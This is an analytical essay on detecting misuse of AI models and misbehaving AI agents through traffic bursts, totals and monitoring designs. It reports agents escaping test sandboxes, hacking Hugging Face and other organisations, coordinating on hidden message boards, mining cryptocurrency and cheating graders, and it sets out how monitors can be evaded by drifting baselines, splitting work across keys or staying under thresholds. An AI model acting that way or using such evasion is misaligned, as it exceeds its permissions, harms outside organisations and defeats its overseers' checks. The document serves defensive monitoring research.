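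The synchronised accounts in DeepSeek's earlier campaign of over 150,000 exchanges are an example of such coordination. Anthropic thought the operators were load balancing, or spreading work across accounts to get more done, keep the system reliable and avoid detection. This keeps any one account from standing out, but it can also make the accounts' activity rise and fall together. A monitor that compares accounts could detect this pattern even if each account stayed within its own baseline.

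Xiaomi's campaign followed a public event, a free trial of one of its own models that the company later extended. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data, and most of this traffic began just as the trial was ending. A provider that knew about the trial would have had reason to watch those weeks more closely, much as Yueshen and Zhang knew which minutes to examine around a Federal Reserve announcement.

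### Harm that no single exchange revealed

A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as having only human members. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day.

That is about 36 messages a day per persona and seven per customer, which is ordinary for a chat service. The studio's standing instructions to the model looked like those of a legitimate companion app. No exchange showed the deception or the charges for messages. In a few sampled cases, such as when a customer disclosed a serious illness, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model stayed in character.

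The activity was sustained for at least the two weeks recorded, but neither its total nor its daily pattern would distinguish the studio from an honest companion service with the same number of customers. The studio differed in what its apps told customers and in the features it hid from app-store reviewers, neither of which was part of the traffic.

Some operations use each account too briefly to show a pattern over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. No account had a baseline against which to detect a burst, or a total large enough to be worth measuring. OpenAI named the activity ScopeCreep and found it through what it calls its scaled cyber-abuse detection process.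 OpenAI doesn't explain whether the process linked the accounts first or recognised one of the conversations.

The opposite problem arises when many people share an account. In another case, Anthropic found an account that a reseller had opened shortly before use. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it in a few days. One of them used about an hour of that time to write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account as a whole showed a burst, but the burst came from the reseller's combined business and revealed nothing about the application. (Anthropic does not allege that the researchers in its biology cases intended harm.)

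Google Threat Intelligence Group also found malicious software, HONESTCUE, that sends Gemini a fixed prompt and runs the code it gets back. The prompt would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know what had sent it. The requests would arrive whenever the software ran, so their timing might depend more on the victims than on the attacker.

### Intrusions in hours, stolen keys for weeks

Attacks on computer networks produced the clearest bursts. Anthropic investigated several operators whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they started with a single stolen developer token, a code that works like a password, and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An operator who used AI agents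 for most of the work copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

The same group's operation combined bursts with sustained activity. Its intrusions were bursts, but during one of them the group stole an organisation's API key, which it then used for about three weeks to attack others.

A French-speaking activist sustained a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. They targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, including parties, media outlets and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. A program switched among the keys so that the activist's requests blended in with those of the rightful owners, much as the insider in Kyle's model hides among noise traders.

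These cases only partly fit the expectation that a thief will use a stolen key up quickly. Resellers of stolen access do, rotating in new keys as the old ones run out. But the two thefts with a reported duration lasted about three weeks and a month. That may be partly because thefts that owners notice within an hour end too soon to be written about. Anthropic gives no daily counts for the stolen keys, so it is unclear whether the owners' usage showed a noticeable spike.

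Another Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using nearly the same method on each. This is the best example of a campaign-wide burst. Its timing would have been harder to see in individual accounts because the attacker's tools switched automatically from the attacker's own API keys to a victim's keys after stealing them. A provider that scored each key separately would have seen one customer's usage fall and an apparently unrelated customer's usage rise.

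### Misuse at an office pace

Propaganda and surveillance operations tended to follow a regular work routine. Anthropic removed an account that a Russian-speaking operator used to prepare daily content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A Chinese operation that wrote reports on dissidents for officials processed 15 to 30 or more news articles a day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, whose operators generated daily reports on their victims and appeared to be dealing with hundreds of people at a time. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a Chinese hacking group used Gemini on several days each week throughout its attacks.

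All four cases were sustained, and none had an obvious deadline. This fits the idea that patient misuse produces few bursts, but the descriptions aren't detailed enough to rule out bursts lasting hours or days.

A long record can still suggest where such users work. OpenAI found a small set of accounts that were mostly active during business hours in mainland China and asked about American officials and federal buildings. One message at 10 a.m. Beijing time means little, but weeks of messages at those hours are useful evidence that a user is breaking the rules of a provider that doesn't offer its models in China. The timing isn't evidence of espionage, because most people in China also work during the day.

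Some influence operations produced material in batches and published it later. One person in Bangladesh used a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The recorded output of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories amounts to about 100 batches, or only three or four for each of the operator's 29 accounts. Another program scheduled the finished videos for release, sometimes a month or more ahead.

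The AI provider could therefore have seen occasional batches while viewers saw a steady stream of videos. The repetition may have been easier to detect than the volume, since people seldom ask for exactly the same quantities dozens of times. A Kenyan operator also asked for tweets in groups of exactly 50, but used the same template to advertise shops, so the routine alone did not distinguish political deception from ordinary marketing.

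Some reports don't include enough detail to reconstruct even this much. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts by what they wrote, but gives no request counts or durations.

### What a count of techniques misses

Besides request volume, a provider might count the different attack techniques that an account has asked about. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

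The median account used 16 techniques. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the count explains about 7% of the variation in risk. The operator with the maximum score of 100 was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. That operator used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

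The count also failed to show a change over time. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. (Guru and colleagues note that better detection may account for some of the rise in risk.)

Knowing which techniques an account used was more informative. Fifty-four accounts used Claude for lateral movement, or going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. They scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. The highest-scoring operator stood out for using an agent that linked many stages of an attack and decided what to do next with little human help. This might be visible in the order and speed of steps within a session, but a count over the account's lifetime includes neither.

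The study did not measure how requests were spread over time, so it does not compare bursts with totals. Sixteen techniques could have been used in one night or over six months. The study also contains no innocent accounts, so it can't show how many security professionals a rule based on lateral movement would flag. It includes only accounts with enough detail for Guru and colleagues to classify, and the risk scores are Anthropic's own judgement of how concerning each case was.

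### What first exposed them

Where a provider names the first clue, it is usually something other than a rise in requests.

| Case | Time profile | First clue reported |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi | Sustained | None |
| DeepSeek | Sustained for at least 14 days in July | None |
| MiniMax and Zhipu | Mixed | None |
| Dating apps | Sustained | None |
| ShinyHunters | Mixed | None |
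| Attack on thirty AI companies | Burst | None |
| French-speaking activist | Sustained | None |
| ScopeCreep | One conversation per account | Cyber-abuse detection |
| Extraction of Gemini's reasoning | Unknown | Real-time detection |
| Central African radio station | Sustained | Tip from outside investigators |
| Kenyan tweets | Repeated batches | Tip from OpenAI |
| Chikungunya research | Unknown | One blocked request |

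The last case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. That single exchange led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

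Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which showed that the supposedly independent sites were working together. This useful burst occurred outside Anthropic's own traffic, and Claude could have written the articles at any time before they were published.

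Companies also share leads. OpenAI's tip about Kenya was about someone who had returned after a ban. In 2025, OpenAI found a Chinese influence operation through a lead from Meta.

Volume may have played a part even where the entries are blank. Anthropic lists massive volume concentrated in a few areas as one sign of distillation, and it looks for irregular activity in metadata to identify proxy accounts. Providers also have good reason not to tell attackers exactly which signal exposed them.

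Anthropic chose the cases in its reports because they were notable, and says they are not typical of misuse. The cases also exclude people who weren't caught, as cases of prosecuted insiders do. The reports show that misuse can continue for weeks or months, sometimes at an ordinary rate per account, but not how common such misuse is.

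## Does misbehaviour by AI agents show up as bursts?

A person directed the model in all of those campaigns, but AI agents can also take harmful actions that nobody requested. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during similar tests, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face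 breach* (2026).

The companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about agents that customers use. The delays below are measured from the start of the activity until the company acted on it. The last column concerns an average over all the agents in the tests.

| Event | How the company noticed | Delay | Would an average have shown it? |
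|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave one another messages on a shared server, from 12 May | A team saw an agent doing so in late May | 54 days | Probably not |
| Agents take control of the server, from 26 June | Alert on 27 June, outage on 4 July | 9 days | Yes, in the server's load |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Alert on 19 July about other activity | 9 days | Probably not |
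| Claude enters three organisations' systems, first in April | Review of transcripts in July | About 3 months | No |
| Claude enters other systems in January | Second review in August | About 7 months | No |

### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's first automatic warning came from a burst of activity. On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines on a network for a way in. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the sweep to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The burst detector had worked within a day, but the agents kept control of the server for another eight days.

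The second warning was the agents' sustained heavy use of the server, which made it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, removed the agents' access and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people leading this response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen it in May. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

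Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed the agents' activity in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of roughly 560 messages and files an hour. The rate peaked on 11 July, when hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face.

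OpenAI's schedule partly shaped this burst. More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many runs had ended. The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands in the tests. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so the expected number of messages between them was zero. Anyone counting these messages would have noticed the problem within hours, whether they looked for bursts or at the total.

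Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the break-in because several signals occurred together. The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face announced it the following Thursday. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about unusual calls to its identity systems. Those calls came from a separate attack by its agents on OpenAI itself.

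OpenAI says its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Such monitors already covered most of its internal coding agents in July but did not run on these tests.

### One agent among thousands

Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Each was a long piece of work by a single agent. Anthropic later estimated that the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

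In one run, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. Averaged over all 141,006 runs, that is 0.06 targets per run. Anthropic believed that the test environment had no internet access, so the expected number of outside connections was again zero, and the first one would have justified an alarm.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. But when a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed and run it. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review weeks later.

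After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in all, too few to show up in an average over 481 million transcripts.

*AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox, Opened SSH Tunnels, and Mined Crypto* reports that during its training, ROME, an experimental agent from Alibaba, probed internal systems, connected to an outside server and used the training processors to mine cryptocurrency. The training servers reportedly set off a run of firewall alerts, but it is unclear how long the activity had lasted before anyone acted. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the training system runs multiple environments, each in its own sandbox. A firewall that scores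 whole servers would therefore mix the traffic of several agents. Average processor use probably wouldn't have shown the mining, because training already keeps processors busy.

### How much of their agents' work companies check

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The company checks a larger share of its employees' use of agents. ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, lists the sampling rates. One monitor covers all extended reasoning that models produce in common agent programs, but only 5% of it in another category of traffic that shows signs of tool use. A second covers 25% of consequential tool calls by common coding agents.

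Sampling is more likely to catch prolonged misbehaviour than brief misbehaviour. If a monitor has a 5% chance of reading each of an agent's outputs and recognises every harmful one it reads, it has a 5% chance of catching an agent that produces one harmful output, a 64% chance if there are 20, and a 99% chance if there are 100. A burst of only a few harmful outputs is therefore easy to miss, however extreme they are.

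People can also dismiss correct alerts, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Misbehaviour might come in bursts because agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each experiment fixed in advance. Each agent had to write a program that a set of tests would check. One test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

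Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

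Misbehaviour that spreads this way occurs in clusters. Suppose there are 100 teams of ten agents and 10% of the agents cheat. If they decide independently, only about one team in 600 should contain five or more cheaters. If cheating spreads to every member of any team where it starts, ten teams may consist entirely of cheaters while the other 90 have none. The average is 10% in both cases, but scoring each team separately would reveal an obvious difference.

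Copying probably doesn't fully explain the gap between 44% and 2%. Vaid chose where to put the first cheater, but later cheaters emerged on their own, and neighbours may have had the same reasons to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although they had no cheat to copy, compared with two of 314 agents when the shared record was empty. Agents facing the same obstacle can therefore produce a cluster of cheating without copying each other.

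The study measures time in rounds, so it cannot show whether a cluster would look like a burst in deployment. Cheating in the networks grew by about 40% a round. If a round took ten minutes, cheating would almost triple in half an hour, but if a round took a day, a monitor would see a gradual rise over several days. The experiments also made the agents work in step, though deployed agents often don't.

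The experiments also do not show how often a first cheat would occur in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how fast such behaviour can spread. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. These agents were not a random sample, because many had come across the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task.

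### Unusual logs

Researchers have also tried to detect failures from agents' logs without defining each kind of failure in advance. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for teams of agents using autoencoders, which are models that compress a record and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal runs reconstructs similar runs well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

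One of the autoencoders takes measures of activity as input, such as how long each agent ran and how many tokens and tool calls it used. Another takes numerical summaries of what the agents wrote, and a third combines the two. Solomon and colleagues expect the activity detector to be suited to detecting failures such as repeated steps and exhausted resources, and the text detector to detecting agents that drift from their task or whose actions contradict their reasoning.

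An agent that repeats a failed step a thousand times will have an unusual duration and token count, but one that leaves a single failed test out of its final report will have almost ordinary ones. The text detector may not flag the omission either, because a report that leaves out the failure may resemble an honest report of a successful run.

Solomon and colleagues evaluated the system on seven applications, with failures that included hallucinations and attacks through malicious instructions. The detectors compare each run's sequence of steps with those of normal runs, so they can detect an unusual run but not a fault present in nearly every run, including those used for training.

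### Obstacles instead of opportunities

An informed trader chooses when to act, and urgency affects that choice, whereas the agents in these incidents mostly reacted to tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after failing to reach its fictional target.

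Kyle's insider uses extra time to trade gradually, which makes each order harder to notice, whereas OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned.

The timing of a burst may therefore reflect the work people assigned more than an agent's intentions. During training, OpenAI's agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when a tool or internet access was not working. If a shared tool fails, hundreds of agents may meet the same obstacle at once. Most may simply retry, so a monitor would see a burst of innocent activity when misbehaviour was most likely.

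Nobody has reported that these agents timed their actions to avoid a monitor. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers, although some tried to deceive the automated graders. An agent that waited for a quiet moment would be much more like Kyle's insider, so the results on patient traders would apply to it more directly.

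### Misbehaviour that only a total reveals

Some of the earliest evidence in the OpenAI case was a slow trend. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the rate of out-of-bounds probing had risen during training. Regularly averaging that rate could have given a warning before the July tests began. However, OpenAI measured it only afterwards, with monitors it had improved using what it knew about the incident.

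The same review shows that an average over too broad a category can hide a change. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. If agents sent 1,000 unauthorised messages a week, for example, the number that shared data could grow from ten to 100 without changing the total.

Repetition can also make a behaviour significant when it would look trivial in a single transcript. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The notes appeared across many tasks, which was a sign that training had taught the model to try to please whoever was grading it.

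Omissions from reports are harder to count, because someone has to compare each report with what the agent did. Suppose a coding agent normally leaves out a failed test in 2% of its reports, and an update raises this to 3%. To detect the change with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, a company would have to check about 3,000 reports. At 100 reports a week, this would take 30 weeks, and the expected number of omissions would rise only from two a week to three.

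## Which monitoring designs survive these lessons?

Most monitoring rules follow one of five designs: fixed volume limits, spikes against a user's own baseline, change detection that accumulates small deviations, long-run account records, and tests on groups or whole populations. The evidence so far suggests asking five questions about each. Does it catch misuse that a plain count of requests would miss? (VPIN's critics found that it added no information beyond volume and volatility.) Does it work on patient actors? Can gradual misuse contaminate its baseline? Did the detector, or an older version of it, supply the labels used to evaluate it? Can reviewers handle its alarms? The examples below use the same account as before, which averages 60 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20.

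### Fixed volume limits

A fixed limit slows or stops an account once it reaches a set number of requests or cost. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, an agent that retries a failed step every second has to stop after about 17 minutes. A firm with 5,000 invoices to process must spread the work over five days or ask for a higher limit. A typical account in the Alibaba distillation campaign could have continued, since accounts averaged at most 860 exchanges a day at the campaign's peak. Lowering the limit to 100 would catch such accounts, but it would also interrupt the example account on about two ordinary days a quarter, and more often after a product launch.

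Patient actors can evade a fixed limit by staying below it, but the limit still caps the damage when no reviewer is available, and nobody can move it by changing their behaviour gradually. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers such limits in AI Gateway, a service through which a business can route its employees' and agents' requests to AI models. Lu, Johnson and Kumar explain in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* that a business can give each user a budget, then block further requests or switch to a cheaper model when the user has spent it.

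Limits also push operators towards using more accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, points out that a campaign can't send more requests than its number of API keys times the quota for each key. Spreading the work makes each account look more ordinary, but the operator has to divide it among the accounts somehow, and a group test may detect that.

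### Spikes against a user's own baseline

Cloudflare's *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights* (2026) announced a spike alert for AI Gateway in August. It scores sessions by cost. According to the documentation, Cloudflare's *User Insights*, the alert flags a session only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It costs more than twice the user's own 95th percentile over the past 30 days.
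- It costs more than the 99th percentile for all users in the organisation.

In Cloudflare's own traffic, the 95th percentile for all users was $20 and the 99th was $200. If an engineer's personal 95th percentile is $120, a session has to cost more than twice that, $240, to set off the alert. For a colleague whose 95th percentile is $3, twice that is only $6, so a session has to cost more than $200, the 99th percentile for all users.

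The personal condition alone would trigger an alert if the colleague ran a $7 session, and the company-wide condition alone would trigger one every day for someone whose ordinary work costs $210 a session. The company-wide condition also limits the reviewers' work. Only about 1% of sessions can exceed the 99th percentile, so ten thousand sessions should produce at most about 100 alerts.

This protection can make the rule miss changes that the personal baseline is meant to catch. Lu and colleagues justify the baseline with the example of an agent that always spends $5 and then spends $50, a tenfold change that an absolute threshold could miss. The finished rule would also miss this change at Cloudflare's own $200 level.

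Steady misuse raises the personal threshold. Suppose the engineer had 100 sessions in the past 30 days, none costing more than $230, and a thief uses the engineer's key to run $230 sessions. After six of them, the thief's sessions make up more than 5% of the record, so the 95th percentile is $230 and the threshold has risen from $240 to $460. Six more sessions at $450 raise it to $900. The thief has now spent $4,080 without an alert. A thief who runs one $190 session a day doesn't need to raise the threshold first, and can spend $5,700 a month.

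The rule should catch a thief who works quickly or a runaway agent if the cost falls within one session. It misses the same work split across cheap sessions, and misbehaviour that costs little, such as deleting the wrong files. A retry loop that costs one cent per request would have to run more than 20,000 times to trigger the rule. A large batch job or a developer who puts a whole codebase into every prompt can also trigger it, and a product launch could produce many alerts in the same week.

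User Insights alerts an administrator but doesn't block anyone. The administrator can ask the employee what happened, which a model provider's reviewer usually can't do. Cloudflare has not reported how many alerts turned out to involve misuse, or whether the rule works better than a list of the most expensive users.

### Change detection

A CUSUM accumulates small deviations, so it can catch someone whose activity never spikes. One designed for an increase of half a standard deviation, with the earlier threshold of 9.1, takes about 73 days to detect ten extra requests a day. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the method within a single prompt. The test detects a sustained rise in how unpredictable the tokens are, which can reveal machine-optimised jailbreak text, and tolerates the brief fluctuations in ordinary prompts.

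Innocent changes also add to the score. If a product launch adds 20 requests a day for a week, the account's score rises by only 2.6 and then falls. But if the customer keeps using the new product at that rate, the alarm comes after about 24 days. A batch job that adds 300 requests at the end of each month raises the score by 7.4. The score falls by 3.6 before the next batch, which takes it past the threshold. A loop of 1,000 retries sets off the alarm on the same day.

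The baseline needs protection from slow growth. Suppose a user's daily total rises by one request every four days, and the monitor compares each day with the average of the previous 30. The average rises along with the activity, so the user is never more than about four requests above it, which is too little to make the score climb steadily. After a year the account sends 150 requests a day instead of 60, probably without an alarm. A monitor that kept the original baseline would raise an alarm in about ten weeks, but it would also flag every honest customer whose usage had grown as fast.

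Khilar tested this tactic against the group tests described earlier. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds, detection fell from 95% to 12% in one experiment and from 98% to 32% in another. Khilar recommends keeping frozen baselines alongside the rolling ones and checking how far the thresholds have drifted.

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied models whose performance declined from the first turn of a conversation, so the baseline period already included the decline. In one replay, no detector configuration caught more than 6.7% of later changes. Even after the researchers removed the early decline, a CUSUM rule developed on one model caught only six of 18 changes in a second model and one of 18 in a third.

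Setting the threshold is difficult for a related reason. Classic methods assume a known or simple baseline distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) considers this assumption impractical for the varied inputs and outputs of generative AI.

### Long-run account records

A running total can reveal steady misuse, but it also flags growing businesses. A provider could instead record what each account has obtained. *Magnet* describes a system in which experts list the components of each attack. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. The marks stay on the account's record permanently, and the system flags the account when it has obtained enough components of any one attack.

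Suppose an attack has four components and the system flags any account that has obtained three of them. If a user obtains one in March, one in May and one in July, the system flags them in July, even if they sent few requests. Requesting the same component again doesn't raise the count, so a retry loop or a batch of similar requests doesn't trigger a flag by itself.

In a test on 336 scenarios, this permanent-record method caught 75.0% of attacks, while a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. A simpler method that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. But this method was harder to defeat. When the researchers flooded a user's history with 25 copies of one attack session, the permanent record's detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the simpler method's fell from 59% to 43%.

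If half the scenarios were attacks, the results imply that about 3.5% of innocent users would be flagged. With 100 misusers among a million accounts, only about one flag in 470 would be correct. The test also favoured the detector, since experts had broken down the attacks both to create the test cases and to tell the system what to look for. It covered two kinds of attack and assumed that each attacker kept one user ID. The detector would miss someone who opened a new account for each component, or someone who attempted an attack that no expert had listed.

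A record that never expires also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose an innocent account has a 1% chance each month of acquiring each of three components, independently. After one year, 0.15% of innocent accounts hold all three, but after five years 9% do. A web developer, who writes login pages and email software, would probably acquire all three sooner. Deleting old entries would reduce these false alarms, but a patient user could then wait for them to expire.

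### Groups and whole populations

Group tests look for accounts that resemble one another too closely. Brown and colleagues' monitor does this by comparing the content of requests. In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while flagging 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75% and flagged 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor had to flag 4.3% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of campaigns, while the monitor that read conversations separately had to flag 9.0%. Grouping roughly halved the false alarms, but 4,300 per 100,000 harmless conversations is still too many for people to review.

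Khilar's newer study uses only the times when requests arrive and answers finish. Most scripts wait for one answer before sending the next request, so a campaign with eight workers never has more than eight requests in progress, however many accounts it uses. If eight workers share 40 accounts and are busy 80% of the time, the number of requests in progress has about a fifth of the variance it would have if the accounts were independent.

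Timing is most useful for extending a case that a provider has already opened. Khilar gave a timing-based method 20% of a campaign's accounts and had it rank 742 accounts after 20 minutes of traffic. When the campaign's software chose accounts at random, the method ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92% to 95% of the time. But it also scored 100% on a legitimate company that divided its work among its own accounts. It did no better than chance on agents that used a new account for each task. An operator who gives each worker its own account leaves the same pattern as an honest batch job. A search of production traffic that started without any known accounts failed to find planted campaigns.

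Tests on a whole population do not identify individuals, and a product launch can trigger them by changing everyone's behaviour at once. Xie (2026) writes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that after such a change, a provider may need to suspend its old calibration and rebuild it.

### A tenfold improvement on 28 cases

Field results for anomaly detectors are rare, but one comes from the security company CrowdStrike. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding intruders who misuse the company's security platform, for example by logging in with a stolen password and switching off a customer's defences. The system combines data on the user's browser, network address, company, potentially dangerous actions and any open security investigation. It discards the events that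 look most ordinary, then scores the rest using warning signs that investigators have ranked by seriousness.

Drew and colleagues report that the system finds misuse about ten times as effectively as the company's existing rules. That figure comes from 28 known cases. The system caught 11 of them (39%) and the rules caught one (4%). If the rules had caught one more, the ratio would have been 5.5. The researchers also tuned the system on the data they used for this comparison. Some of the known cases came from the rules' alerts and others from investigations and staged attacks, so the comparison leaves out any misuse that nobody had noticed.

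A five-month live trial gives better evidence. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system, about one in eight, and 71 of the 1,925 from the rules, about one in 27. The rules found three times as many cases, but their high-priority alerts missed 19 of the new system's 23, so the company probably benefits from running both. Nobody checked the events that neither system flagged, so the trial can't show how much misuse both missed.

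The study doesn't compare the system with a simple count of activity, and an intruder can change the system's baseline. The system rates a browser by how often the user has used it before. If an account has 99 recorded events in Chrome and an intruder adds 100 in Firefox, the estimated probability of Firefox rises from almost zero to about half.

### The five tests compared

| Design | Beats plain volume? | Works on patient actors? | Baseline protected? | Labels independent of the detector? | Can reviewers cope? |
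|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | No | No | Yes | None needed | Yes, if software enforces it |
| Spike against own baseline | Not tested | No | No | No results published | Yes, at most about 1% of sessions |
| Change detection | Not tested on misuse | Yes, within one account | Only with a frozen copy | Not tested on misuse | Only if few accounts are growing |
| Record of components | Probably, since it ignores volume | Yes, within one account | Yes, but errors accumulate | Partly | Not when misuse is rare |
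| Group test | Yes, in simulations | Yes, if accounts coordinate | Only with a frozen copy | Yes, researchers planted the campaigns | Mainly when extending a known case |

No design passes every test. Fixed limits and personal spikes are the easiest designs for reviewers to manage, but also for a patient actor to evade.

### Sharing a false-alarm budget

A provider can run short and long tests together by splitting its acceptable false-alarm rate between them. Suppose it accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent accounts per quarter. It can allow 0.5% for a test on each account's busiest day and 0.5% for a test on its quarterly total. The combined rate can't exceed 1%, even if the tests are correlated. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni method.

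Under the earlier normal model, the threshold rises from 3.69 to 3.86 for the busiest day and from 2.33 to 2.58 for the total. The chance of catching a one-day burst of 100 extra requests falls from 90% to 87%, and the chance of catching ten extra requests a day throughout the quarter falls from 99% to just over 98%. Using only one of the tests would avoid these small drops but miss about 95% of the misuse that the other was designed to find.

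The reviewers' limited capacity reduces detection more. A false-alarm budget of 1% allows 10,000 false alarms in a million accounts. If the team can review only 1,000, the budget has to fall to 0.1%, and the two detection rates fall to about 73% and 93%. The provider could give more of the budget to the more harmful kind of misuse instead of dividing it equally. It could also use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of accusations that are false, a measure closer to what reviewers experience.

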